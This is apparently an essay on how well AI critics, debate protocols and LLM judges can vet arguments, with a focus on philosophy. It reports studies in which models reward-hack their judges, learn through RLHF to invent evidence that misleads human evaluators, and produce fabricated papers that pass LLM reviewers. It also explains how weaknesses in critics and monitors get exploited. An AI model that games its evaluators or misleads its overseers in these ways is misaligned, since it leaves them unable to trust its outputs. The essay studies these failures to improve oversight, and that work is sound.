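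Beth Barnes, who introduced the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the mathematics in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether the problem is serious, and Irving agreed. She pointed out that a judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part is doing so without ignoring honest arguments. She doubted that the new protocol solved her original examples. As she understood the stability condition, it excluded any argument that needs all its steps to be right.

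Irving also explained that the guarantee assumes the two models have roughly the same knowledge. If the prover is stronger or very different, it may find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. This makes the result less useful to a developer who trains a generator against a fixed critic, because the generator may gain knowledge that the critic lacks.

### Experiments with language models

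In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first attempt to train language models in the full protocol. They used small Llama models, mostly with one billion parameters, on reading comprehension questions with known answers, and had larger models judge the final subclaims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear improvement either.

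Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, but they don't think it refutes the protocol. They list the models' size and the shallow debates as limitations. If a model can't divide a question about a story into relevant parts, its failure is weak evidence about what a stronger model could learn. The experiment also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it didn't test the problem the protocol was meant to solve.

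In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic helped a weaker judge assess code and logic problems only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. When an argument is obfuscated, the critic can't name a particular mistake, so the judge has nothing specific to check.

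The critic then has to persuade the judge of the right answer some other way. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), this seems considerably harder for a model to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. Irving wrote in 2025 that experiments since the original debates had been too limited to detect obfuscation. Newer studies don't seem to have filled this gap. Carro and colleagues, for instance, acknowledge that their questions were difficult because they required specialised knowledge, not many steps of reasoning.

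### Training models to write checkable arguments

Developers can also train the generator to write arguments that a weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions were correct. They then trained a larger model, the prover, by rewarding it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. They repeated this over several rounds, training the verifier each time on solutions from earlier provers.

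When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answers, people with limited time found its solutions hard to assess. As checkability training progressed, people became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, whose mistakes grew subtler. Training against a verifier can therefore make false arguments more convincing to people too.

Training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the checkable model's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They tried to avoid the loss by training one model to solve the problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. In their own experiment with small models, this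 kept accuracy at 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while the model trained with the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. But they did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may make mistakes even when following a prescribed check.

A more basic problem with using this kind of training in philosophy is the lack of an answer key. Kirchner and colleagues could reward the helpful prover for being right because they had the correct answers. In philosophy, a developer could reward a prover only for being convincing, which would make the helpful and sneaky roles the same.

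### Philosophical arguments with no agreed steps

Philosophers have long known a kind of argument that resembles an obfuscated one. In one example, 101 witnesses each assert in court something they believe to be false. The first is certain that the jury will believe him, the second thinks there is a 99% chance, and so on down to the last, a frightened witness who is certain that nobody will. A defender argues that the first witness intends to deceive, and that if any witness does, so does the next, because one percentage point can't make the difference. It follows that the frightened witness intends to deceive.

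A critic who rejects the conclusion can say that one of the 100 steps must be wrong, but not which. This is a version of the sorites paradox, the puzzle that arises from the claim that losing one hair never makes a man bald. People can resist it because they know the pattern and are surer about the frightened witness than about the steps. But more computing power wouldn't help the critic find the wrong step. RSA-2048 has definite factors that a long enough calculation would find. Philosophers disagree about whether a row like this has a definite point at which the intention to deceive stops, and they have no procedure for finding one.

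Prover-estimator debate would struggle here too, because most people would accept any single step they had to judge. If the estimator gives each step 99% because one of them is false, the prover can say this is too low and gain a little every time. If the estimator gives every step 100% to match people's verdicts, its estimates imply that the frightened witness intends to deceive. Charlie Steiner raised the general problem in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. If people's judgments are biased, a prover can choose subclaims that make those judgments inconsistent, and the estimator must then contradict either the people or itself. Irving agreed that such biases are a big issue.

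Philosophers also disagree about how to divide an argument into steps. If a witness asserted something he believed to be false, one philosopher may infer that he lied, while another may accept that fact but deny that it settles whether he lied. If the prover chooses the division, it can leave the disputed inference out of the list of subclaims. Philosophical premises are also often less certain than steps in a calculation. If an argument has ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only about 60%.

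Philosophers often give several reasons for the same view, which might make their arguments more stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence, but they ask whether a human judge could tell that the evidence is independent. The frightened witness, the spokesman who denies an invasion on television and the hostage who reads out a false statement are seemingly separate objections to "whoever lies intends to deceive", but all three depend on people's sense of what counts as lying and may all fail if that sense is mistaken. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions involving value judgments from their proposal for using debate, so it would leave out much of ethics.

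### When a true argument is long

A judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument, because some true conclusions need long arguments. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is more than 100 pages long. Experts may also have justified beliefs that they can't support with an argument a layperson could check, because their confidence rests on long experience. The OpenAI team thought such cases were much more common than cases where an expert could write out such an argument.

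Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could require proofs of mathematical claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and keep prover-estimator debate for less precise claims. If philosophers write an argument out as premises and logical steps, a program can likewise check the logic while critics concentrate on the premises. An argument with 1,000 valid steps from three premises may then be easier to assess than one with ten steps and a new premise at each. Critics still have to check that the formal premises mean the same as the original sentences.

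Critics can also test a long argument by checking what its conclusion implies. If the theory of seven grades implies that a witness with a fifth-grade intention will be disappointed when nobody believes him, a witness who has that intention but isn't disappointed would refute it. A critic can look for such a witness without finding the mistake in the forty-page argument, as long as the defender has said how to recognise a fifth-grade intention.

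If critics can neither check an argument nor test its conclusion, the judge should record it as undecided. Buhl and colleagues accept a similar outcome for unstable arguments, where the protocol would give no answer, though they note that the protocol wouldn't be very useful if this happened with a large share of questions. The developer should also reward an undecided argument less than one that critics could check and did not refute. Otherwise training won't favor checkable arguments, and the generator may learn to make its arguments needlessly long.

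## What surviving a critic is worth as evidence

If critics understand an argument, look hard for a flaw and find none, our confidence in the argument should rise by an amount that depends on how often those critics miss flaws. If they would have accepted almost any argument, their failure to refute this one is only weak evidence that it is sound, however many objections they raised.

### Severe tests

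Popper called a theory "corroborated" to the extent that it has survived severe tests, and he thought their severity mattered more than their number. A test is severe if the theory predicts something that would be surprising given everything else we know. The astronomers who photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun in 1919 tested Einstein's theory severely, because it predicted that the Sun would bend starlight twice as much as Newton's physics predicted. For Popper, passing a test also counts only if people sincerely tried to refute the theory. He took corroboration to describe how well a theory has performed so far, not how probable it is, and he thought a bold theory could be better corroborated than a cautious one.

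Mayo makes severity a property of the testing procedure. On her account, passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. Her version suits machine critics better than Popper's requirement of sincerity, because a developer can count how many flawed arguments a critic catches.

The same idea has a simple form in terms of odds:

odds that the argument is sound, after it survives = odds before × P(survives | sound) / P(survives | flawed).

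The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose sound arguments survive a critic 80% of the time and flawed ones 5%, which makes the ratio 16. Someone who was 50% confident that an argument was sound should then be 94% confident after it survives, and someone who was 10% confident should be 64% confident. Neither Popper nor Mayo wanted to turn test results into probabilities of truth, and Mayo objects to relying on prior odds at all. But they agree that passing a test is no evidence for a claim if it would have passed just as easily were it false. The ratio reflects this, because it falls to 1 when flawed arguments survive as often as sound ones.

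The likelihood ratio can also fall below 1. That happened in the example of the 1,000 replies, where evasions survived each round more often than honest repairs did, so survival was evidence that a reply was evasive.

### How many attempts the survivor took

Suppose a developer tells the generator which conclusion to defend and lets it keep trying until one of its arguments survives. Assume for simplicity that all its arguments are sound if the conclusion is true and flawed if it is false. The probability that at least one argument survives in n attempts is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ for a false conclusion and 1 − 0.2ⁿ for a true one. The second probability is close to 1 after a few attempts.

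| Attempts allowed | Chance that a false conclusion gets a surviving argument | Confidence in the conclusion, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 94% |
| 5 | 23% | 82% |
| 20 | 64% | 61% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

If a generator makes 100 attempts to get an argument past a critic, the argument that survives gives no evidence about whether its conclusion is true, even if it is word for word the same as one that survived on the first attempt. A reader who sees only the surviving argument will think the evidence is that this argument survived, when it is that the generator found one that did.

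Readers would recover much of the lost information if the developer also reported the failures. Out of 20 attempts, about 16 arguments should survive if the conclusion is true, and about one if it is false. So a single survivor out of 20 is strong evidence against the conclusion, although the same survivor reported without the failures looks like evidence for it.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that missing one flawed argument for a conclusion makes the critic no more or less likely to miss the next. That is probably wrong in practice, and the figures could overstate or understate how much retrying weakens survival as evidence. Suppose the critic misses 5% of flawed arguments because it misses every one for a few false conclusions and none for the others. Then retrying doesn't help a false conclusion survive, and surviving after many attempts is as good evidence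 as surviving on the first. But a generator that reads the critic's objections before trying again can do better than independent guesses, so 20 attempts may weaken the evidence more than the table suggests.

### Filtering, retrying and training

Searching through many arguments isn't always harmful. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 arguments for different conclusions, half of them sound. If the critic passes about 400 of the 500 sound arguments and 25 of the 500 flawed ones, 94% of the survivors are sound. With 10,000 arguments, the numbers are 4,000 and 250, and the percentage is the same. A larger pool with the same mix doesn't make survival weaker evidence, provided that each argument gets one chance and the developer keeps everything that passes.

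If someone keeps trying new arguments for a fixed conclusion until one survives the critic, survival becomes weaker evidence, even though the critic is just as accurate on each argument. In the table, the worst case is that survival leaves our confidence in the conclusion where it started.

Training against a fixed critic is worse, because it changes which flawed arguments the generator writes. Every critic tends to miss some kinds of flaw, and training rewards the generator for producing them. Suppose that after training, 90% of the generator's sound arguments survive and 60% of its flawed ones do. The likelihood ratio has dropped from 16 to 1.5, so survival now raises the probability that an argument is sound from 50% to only 60%. Retesting the critic on the old collection of flawed arguments wouldn't reveal the problem, because the critic hasn't changed and would still catch 95% of them.

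### Searching too hard against a proxy

Researchers have measured this effect mainly with reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judgment and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. When they selected answers by the proxies' scores, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

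When they picked the highest-scoring of n answers, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the generator would normally write. For this method, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows slowly. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. If picking from 20 answers gave the best results, for example, the formula implies that picking from about 9,700 would be no better than taking an answer at random. Gao and his co-authors settled on the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

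The fall in the gold score matters more than the gap between it and the proxy score. If the proxy score were just true quality plus random noise, selection would favour lucky answers as well as good ones. If quality and noise were also normally distributed with equal variance, true quality would still rise, though only half as much as the proxy score. Since the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must be happening, such as a more troublesome kind of noise or answers that exploit the proxy.

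Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much search a given amount of feedback can support. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the amount of search (d² in the formula above), they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Searching beyond about log M therefore brings no benefit and may do harm. The logarithm grows slowly, so a million comparisons support a gain only about 40% larger than a thousand do. The proof of this limit covers a simplified model of selection, but the formula also fitted experiments well with proxies of several sizes.

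In both studies, a model supplied the "true" scores, and the answers were replies to ordinary requests. Nobody has fitted such a curve to philosophical arguments, so the studies don't establish how many attempts a developer should make before stopping. But they suggest that a developer can't keep searching indefinitely against a critic trained on a few thousand judgments.

### When people and reviewers are the critics

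Training a model can also make people worse critics of its answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model with standard RLHF, then gave people three minutes to decide whether its answers about a long passage were right. People approved the trained model's answers more often than the original model's, though its answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, approval rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers.

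These figures cap the likelihood ratio. Even if people had approved every correct answer, their approval would have multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by at most 2.4 before training and 1.5 after training with the first reward model. The cap might have been higher on easier questions or without the time limit. But the developers of the reward models had not set out to reward deception, so the drop came from ordinary training.

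A model can drift away from human judgment without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays in response to feedback and scores from a second copy of itself. Over five rounds, the second copy's scores rose and stayed high, while human readers' scores fell in the last round. The effect was weaker with GPT-4.

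An argument may get past a critic without being adapted to it. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine learning papers that reported experiments nobody had run. The generator got no feedback from the three models that reviewed the papers. Jiang and colleagues set the pass mark so that the reviewers would accept about 32% of real submissions to a leading conference, matching the conference's own rate. At that mark, the reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how the generator had presented them. Acceptance was therefore no sign that the experiments had taken place. The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers, since conferences also reject sound papers for being uninteresting. Still, it shows that a critic can seem suitably strict without testing for soundness.

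The reviewers also passed papers despite raising concerns about them. Depending on the presentation, o3 gave a passing score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged for integrity concerns. When Jiang and colleagues explicitly asked the reviewers to check for fabrication, they raised more concerns but also accepted more papers. A developer who relies on an overall score can therefore miss an objection the critic has already raised.

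Taken separately, o3's warnings were some evidence of fabrication. In a test on equal numbers of real and fabricated papers, it flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones, so an unflagged paper was three times as likely to be real as fabricated. With a different prompt, which asked only about fabrication, it flagged 98% and 84%. An unflagged paper was then eight times as likely to be real, but only 16% of real papers went unflagged, and the eightfold ratio depends on a single fabricated paper that o3 missed. Making a critic harsher can make survival stronger evidence, but the critic then rejects most good work.

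### Judges that the search learns to please

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated loop in which one language model, the judge, scores the output of another, the optimiser, which then revises it to get a better score. The judge gave higher scores to outputs with certain keywords. Although its instructions didn't mention this, the optimiser began to copy the wording, because that was an easier way to raise its score than doing the task better.

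The same work reports how hard it was to improve a judge of computer code. Over six rounds, the developers compared its scores with experts' ratings of 54 projects. Tighter definitions, caps on the scores for known defects and extra checking steps could not raise agreement past a certain level. Only the last change, making the judge write its reasons before its score, did so, and even then the judge matched the experts exactly on just 52% of projects.

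A judge may be good enough to grade a large batch and still be a poor guide for search. After many rounds of selection, the remaining candidates are usually close in quality, so the judge has to get small differences right. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) tested this on a task where a program could compute the true quality of every output, and found the judges' signals weak. Selecting philosophical arguments poses the same problem, but there is no program to compute their true quality. It is much easier to tell a good argument about lying from a hopeless one than to choose between two careful drafts.

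One proposed defence is to have the judge commit to its own answer before it reads anyone else's, so that a persuasive argument can't mislead it. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found that on a task the judge couldn't solve, this made the results worse in both runs, and in one of them the outputs were only as accurate as the judge's own answer. In philosophy, a judge convinced that liars must intend to deceive would pass arguments for that view and fail good ones against it.

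It isn't always clear whether a higher score means the work has improved. In *Review Arcade* (2026), a model edited papers for ten rounds in response to another model's reviews. Scores rose for 36% of the papers, stayed the same for 42% and fell for 22%. Some edits only polished the prose, while others restructured the paper. The study leaves open how much of the gain in scores came from real improvement.

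### How well models judge philosophical arguments

Most of these experiments could check the judges against correct answers. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tried to measure judgment on questions that have no such answers. They collected 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and other fields, and rated each by hand for how central its target was, how strongly it attacked that target, whether its claims were correct and how clear it was. Their working assumption is that people can agree about an argument while disagreeing about the conclusion. For example, the objection that utilitarianism breaks down with infinite amounts of happiness is nearly irrelevant to someone who defends it only for finite cases, and both utilitarians and their opponents can see that.

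One of the positions is a joke argument that moral conclusions can follow from plain facts. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The human raters gave this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, since the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The raters thought a better critique was that the second premise introduces the moral claim, because it implies that she is right about what people ought to do.

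Cooper and colleagues compared judges by checking whether each model ranked pairs of critiques of the same position in the same order as their main human rater. The error for a reversed pair is the difference between the rater's two scores, so reversing critiques she scored 0.9 and 0.2 counts as an error of 0.7, while reversing 0.45 and 0.43 counts as only 0.02. GPT-5 had the lowest average error of the models tested, at 0.080. That is much better than the 0.173 for random rankings, but still nearly half of it.

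They also measured how far ratings differed on the various qualities. On 209 critiques that two of the human raters had assessed, the second rater's scores differed from the main rater's by an average of 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. Models were usually no better when they reasoned at length before answering. The researchers suspect this is because developers train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming.

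Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and may judge better. But the figures probably overstate how well models criticise selected arguments. Models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques in the collection, and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves were nearly always strong, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising the style. More importantly, little search had gone into finding critiques that would fool the judge being scored. A judge's accuracy on ordinary critiques is weak evidence of its accuracy on what a generator writes after training against it.

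Human ratings have limits too. Six raters independently assessed a smaller set of up to 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. They resolved nearly all their large disagreements, many of which came from reading a position or critique differently, but three remained. Careful people can therefore supply a fairly reliable standard for judging arguments, but the process takes too much time for any developer to repeat it for every draft.

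### What an opponent adds

A critic with a stake in the outcome may catch more errors than a critic that only comments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. In a debate, two models argued for different answers. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model. Debaters and consultants could quote the story, and a program checked whether each quotation was genuine.

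| | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| One advocate | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The two answers were equally likely to be right, so these figures convert directly into odds. The odds that a human judge's verdict was correct were about 7 to 1 after a debate and 3.5 to 1 after hearing a single advocate.

Khan and colleagues made models more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. This made judges less accurate when they heard from a single advocate, as expected from the retrying table. It made them more accurate in debates, because selection helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. The results differ because in a debate the opponent also searches for arguments, and there is usually more to find against a false claim.

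*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by a debate researcher, gives some reasons for caution. In one study, the model judge believed the lone advocate about 90% of the time, which exaggerated the advantage of debate, although the advantage persisted in a later study with a better calibrated judge. Researchers at DeepMind found no benefit on questions with no hidden text to quote. Philosophy is closer to those questions, because everybody can see the case of the frightened witness and an opponent can't win by quoting a page the judge hasn't read.

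Studies of training by debate also have mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that reduction with a fixed judge, relying on the debaters to expose each other's tricks. But Carro and colleagues mention another recent experiment in which debate training improved a model's mathematics while the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In their own work, debate helped people correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI models do so, so replacing human judges with such models may lose much of the benefit.

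### Updating, varying and withholding critics

If a generator learns one critic's weaknesses, a developer can retrain the critic on flawed arguments that it missed. Somebody has to identify those arguments first, which in philosophy means careful human ratings like those of Cooper and colleagues. *PaperCritic* (2026) takes this approach with scientific papers. It uses a collection of individual criticisms labelled for quality to reward a reviewer for sound and substantial criticisms, rather than training it to imitate human reviews. A retrained critic will have new weaknesses, which the generator can start exploiting. Arguments that survived the old version also have to face the new one, because their earlier survival is no evidence that they lack the flaws the critic has only now learned to recognise.

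Using several critics helps to the extent that they miss different things. Suppose the generator has 20 attempts at a conclusion and each argument must survive two critics with the same pass rates as before. If their mistakes are independent, a flawed argument survives both with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The chance that a false conclusion gets a surviving argument in 20 attempts falls from 64% to 5%, and confidence in a conclusion with a surviving argument rises from 61% to 95%. If the second critic instead misses half of the flawed arguments that get past the first, confidence rises only to 72%. Two copies of the same model with different instructions may miss most of the same flaws, in which case the second adds very little.

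More critics also raise more objections, and many of these will be invalid, as were most of the counterexamples that people checked in the definition game. If the judge accepts the invalid ones, sound arguments fail too.

A developer can also keep one critic out of the process until the end. The best model for this comes from statistics, where analysts set aside some data, called a holdout, to check whether a pattern they found in the rest is real. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and five other computer scientists studied what happens when analysts check a model against the holdout, adjust the model and check again. The model gradually fits chance patterns in the holdout as well. In a demonstration using data with no real pattern, a program that repeatedly checked against the holdout appeared to predict correctly more than 60% of the time, although no method could beat 50%.

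Their remedy limits what each check reveals. A program compares the model's performance on the main data with its performance on the holdout. If the two roughly agree, it repeats the figure for the main data, which the analyst already knows. If they clearly differ, it gives the holdout figure with random noise added, but only a limited number of times.

For arguments, this suggests that a held-out critic should see only finished drafts and should not explain its verdicts to the generator. If the developer sends revised drafts back until one passes, the critic is no longer held out. With the same pass rates as before, 20 submissions would reduce confidence from 94% to 61%, as in the retrying table.

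The analogy has an important gap because the mathematical guarantees assume that the holdout is a random sample from the same source as future data, and a single critic isn't a random sample of all possible objections. A developer could come closer to meeting that assumption by collecting a large bank of objections from many people and drawing a few at random for each final test.

Experiments with reserved critics have had mixed results. When Pan and colleagues had another copy of GPT-3.5 rate the essays without seeing the earlier drafts and feedback, its scores stayed close to those of human readers. So even a copy of the same model can be a useful check if it has not taken part in the exchange. The human assessors in Wen and colleagues' experiment had not taken part in training either. Training had optimised the answers against a reward model rather than against these assessors, but it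 still made the assessors easier to fool. The reward model had learned from human judgments and had probably picked up human weaknesses, so a critic kept out of training can still share the blind spot that training exploits.

### Estimating how much a critic misses

The 5% survival rate for flawed arguments has so far been an assumption, and we need an estimate of it to judge how strongly survival supports an argument. To get one, a philosopher can take arguments that seem sound, introduce a mistake into some of them, and give them all to the critic. If the critic catches all of 59 planted flaws, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of flaws of that kind. The unaltered arguments show how often the critic rejects good work.

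People who plant flaws to test a critic tend to choose ones they know how to describe, but selection favours flaws that are hard to notice. The developer therefore also needs people to examine a random sample of the arguments that survived, with enough time to do it properly. If 20 out of 50 sampled arguments are flawed, that rate is a better guide to the rest than any test the critic passed before training. The developer has to repeat the check as training continues, because the critic's miss rate depends on what the generator has learned to write.

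## Does harder selection make surviving claims say less?

Suppose a developer makes a generator's claims face more and more objections and keeps whatever survives. A simple argument suggests that the survivors will say less and less:

1. Other things being equal, a claim that says more is easier to refute.
2. The process rewards survival and nothing else.
3. The generator can choose how much to claim.
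4. So the harder the process selects, the less the surviving claims say.

The first premise follows from the definition of content. Anything that refutes a claim also refutes any stronger version of it, and the stronger version gives critics more cases to test. The other two premises give people a reason and a way to claim less, though nobody has to do so intentionally. But all three premises can fail.

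### A model with three kinds of claim

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 strong, 1,000 middling and 1,000 weak claims, with contents of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05. A strong claim has a 50% chance of surviving each objection, a middling claim 80% and a weak claim 99%, regardless of the outcome of earlier objections.

| Objections faced | Strong claims left | Middling claims left | Weak claims left | Average content |
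|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 500 | 800 | 990 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 31 | 328 | 951 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1 | 107 | 904 | 0.10 |

The average falls in this model only because strong claims drop out faster; no individual claim changes. If the developer then trains the generator to write more claims like the survivors, the next batch will start with an average near 0.10.

Rewarding content as well as survival only delays this result. Suppose each surviving claim is scored by its content and each refuted claim scores zero. A strong claim then has the best expected score against a single objection (0.45, compared with 0.40 for a middling claim), but middling claims do best against two to ten objections and weak claims against eleven or more. This happens because content multiplies a claim's expected score only once, while each new objection multiplies it again by the chance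 of surviving that objection. To make a strong claim as attractive as a weak one after ten objections, the developer would have to reward it about 926 times as much.

The developer could instead multiply a claim's content by the share of objections it survives. Strong claims would then win regardless of the number of objections. But this is a poor rule for a claim like "whoever lies intends to deceive", because one genuine counterexample refutes it even if it has survived 99 other objections.

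### A critic that spares true claims

In the model, every objection has some chance of succeeding, so even a true claim is eventually rejected. In reality, a true claim has no genuine counterexample, so it would always survive if the critic and judge were accurate.

On Popper's measure, a claim with a content of 0.9 has a 10% chance of being true before any evidence comes in. If the generator's claims are no better than guesses, about 100 of its strong claims, 500 of its middling ones and 950 of its weak ones will be true. A perfect critic removes all the others, which leaves the survivors with an average content of 0.25, and further objections don't lower it. Some content is therefore lost by keeping only true claims. The loss is smaller when the generator is more accurate. If half of its strong claims are true instead of a tenth, the average stops falling at 0.38.

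Real judges also uphold bad objections. In the counterexample game, the model judge accepted about twice as many as people did. This error probably affects strong claims more, because they give a critic more cases to misjudge. Suppose each objection wrongly eliminates 10% of the true strong claims, 5% of the true middling ones and 1% of the true weak ones. Average content then falls from 0.25 to 0.19 after ten objections and to 0.08 after fifty. So the first premise leads to a continuing loss of content only if mistaken objections eliminate strong claims more often than weak ones. Making the critic more accurate would help more than making it more lenient.

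A strong claim can also survive because nobody can follow the argument for it, like the theory with seven grades of intention. If the generator also writes 1,000 strong claims of this kind, each with a 99% chance of surviving each objection, the average content after ten objections is 0.48 instead of 0.10. But most of the strong survivors are claims that critics couldn't check, and a developer who measured only content would miss this.

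### What happens to a quality the objective leaves out

The second premise is an instance of a more general problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed a machine whose objective mentions only some of the things a person cares about. They assumed that:

- the person cares about several qualities of the world, and more of any of them is better;
- resources are limited, and reducing one quality frees resources for another;
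- each quality has a lowest possible value;
- the objective always rewards more of the qualities it mentions, and ignores the rest;
- the machine keeps going until it has pushed the objective as high as possible.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles in a final state, every quality the objective leaves out is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted quality were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a quality the objective includes. That would raise the objective, so the process would not have settled.

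One of their examples is a system that recommends content online. Its designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero, and that the system starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being, a total of 16. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. As it shifts resources towards them, the total can rise to 20, when all four stand at 5. If it continues, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1.

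Their second theorem gives a condition for unlimited loss, which is that for any level of satisfaction, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a state of the world pushed too far in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds, every incomplete objective eventually drives the person's satisfaction below any given level, provided an omitted quality can fall far enough. If it doesn't hold, at least some incomplete objectives avoid this outcome.

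Popper's measure of content gives a simple case of the first theorem. A claim's probability and content always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. A process that maximises probability alone ends with a tautology, which has zero content. The second theorem is less worrying here because content can't fall below zero, so the result is useless but not arbitrarily bad.

For arguments, the assumption most likely to fail is that making a claim less specific always makes it more likely to survive objections. A forecaster who has already seen a die land on six gains nothing by saying only that it landed on an even number. Likewise, a generator that has found a true claim gains nothing by weakening it if the critic is accurate. There is a trade-off between specificity and survival when the generator is unsure or the critic makes mistakes.

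Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined two remedies. If the machine holds every omitted quality constant, and the remaining ones count in the objective as they do for the person, any gain in the objective is a real gain for the person. The person can also revise the objective periodically to add whichever qualities have come to matter most, which works if the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly for the person to react.

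Many tasks already fix the content of the claim, so the third premise is false for them. If a developer asks for the best defence of "whoever lies intends to deceive", a defence of "some liars intend to deceive" answers a different question. As long as the judge notices the substitution, the generator can't gain by claiming less. But its arguments are still selected for surviving objections, so it may redefine "lie" or write an argument too long to check.

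### Experiments that measure how specific claims are

Most of the relevant experiments concern factual questions, where researchers can compare a model's claims with Wikipedia or search results. A common score is factual precision, the share of a text's statements that the evidence supports. Like survival of objections, this score doesn't measure how informative each statement is.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how easily a model can inflate such scores. They trained a small Mistral model to fill biographies with statements that are true of nearly anyone, and its score on FActScore, a popular measure of factual precision, rose from 54.0% to 83.0%. Another version that repeated easy facts scored 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a 2019 model with very little factual knowledge, scored 82.2% after they trained it to write trivial biographies.

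The correction removes statements that follow from others in the text. It then gives each remaining statement a weight of −log p, where p is its probability given only things true of almost anyone in the category, such as "this person exists". With natural logarithms, a statement with a probability of 99% has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 4.6. The weight rises as probability falls, so it tracks content, as Popper's measure does. With the correction, the trivial Mistral biographies scored 36.2% and the ordinary ones 49.6%. GPT-2's trivial biographies scored less than 1%.

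Jiang and colleagues showed that scoring for factual precision rewards trivial claims. They deliberately trained their models to make such claims, so their results don't show that a model rewarded for factual precision will start making them on its own.

There is some evidence that models write more vaguely after ordinary training for accuracy. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), two annotators rated the detail of a trained model's biographies on a three-point scale, ignoring whether they were true. They gave only 37% the top score, whereas the untrained model's biographies were always quite detailed. Some of the loss came from 17 answers in which the model declined to write anything, but the rest were vaguer too. The paper treats vagueness as one way to become more factual, separate from refusing to answer. The ratings come close to measuring content, but the check was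 small and subjective.

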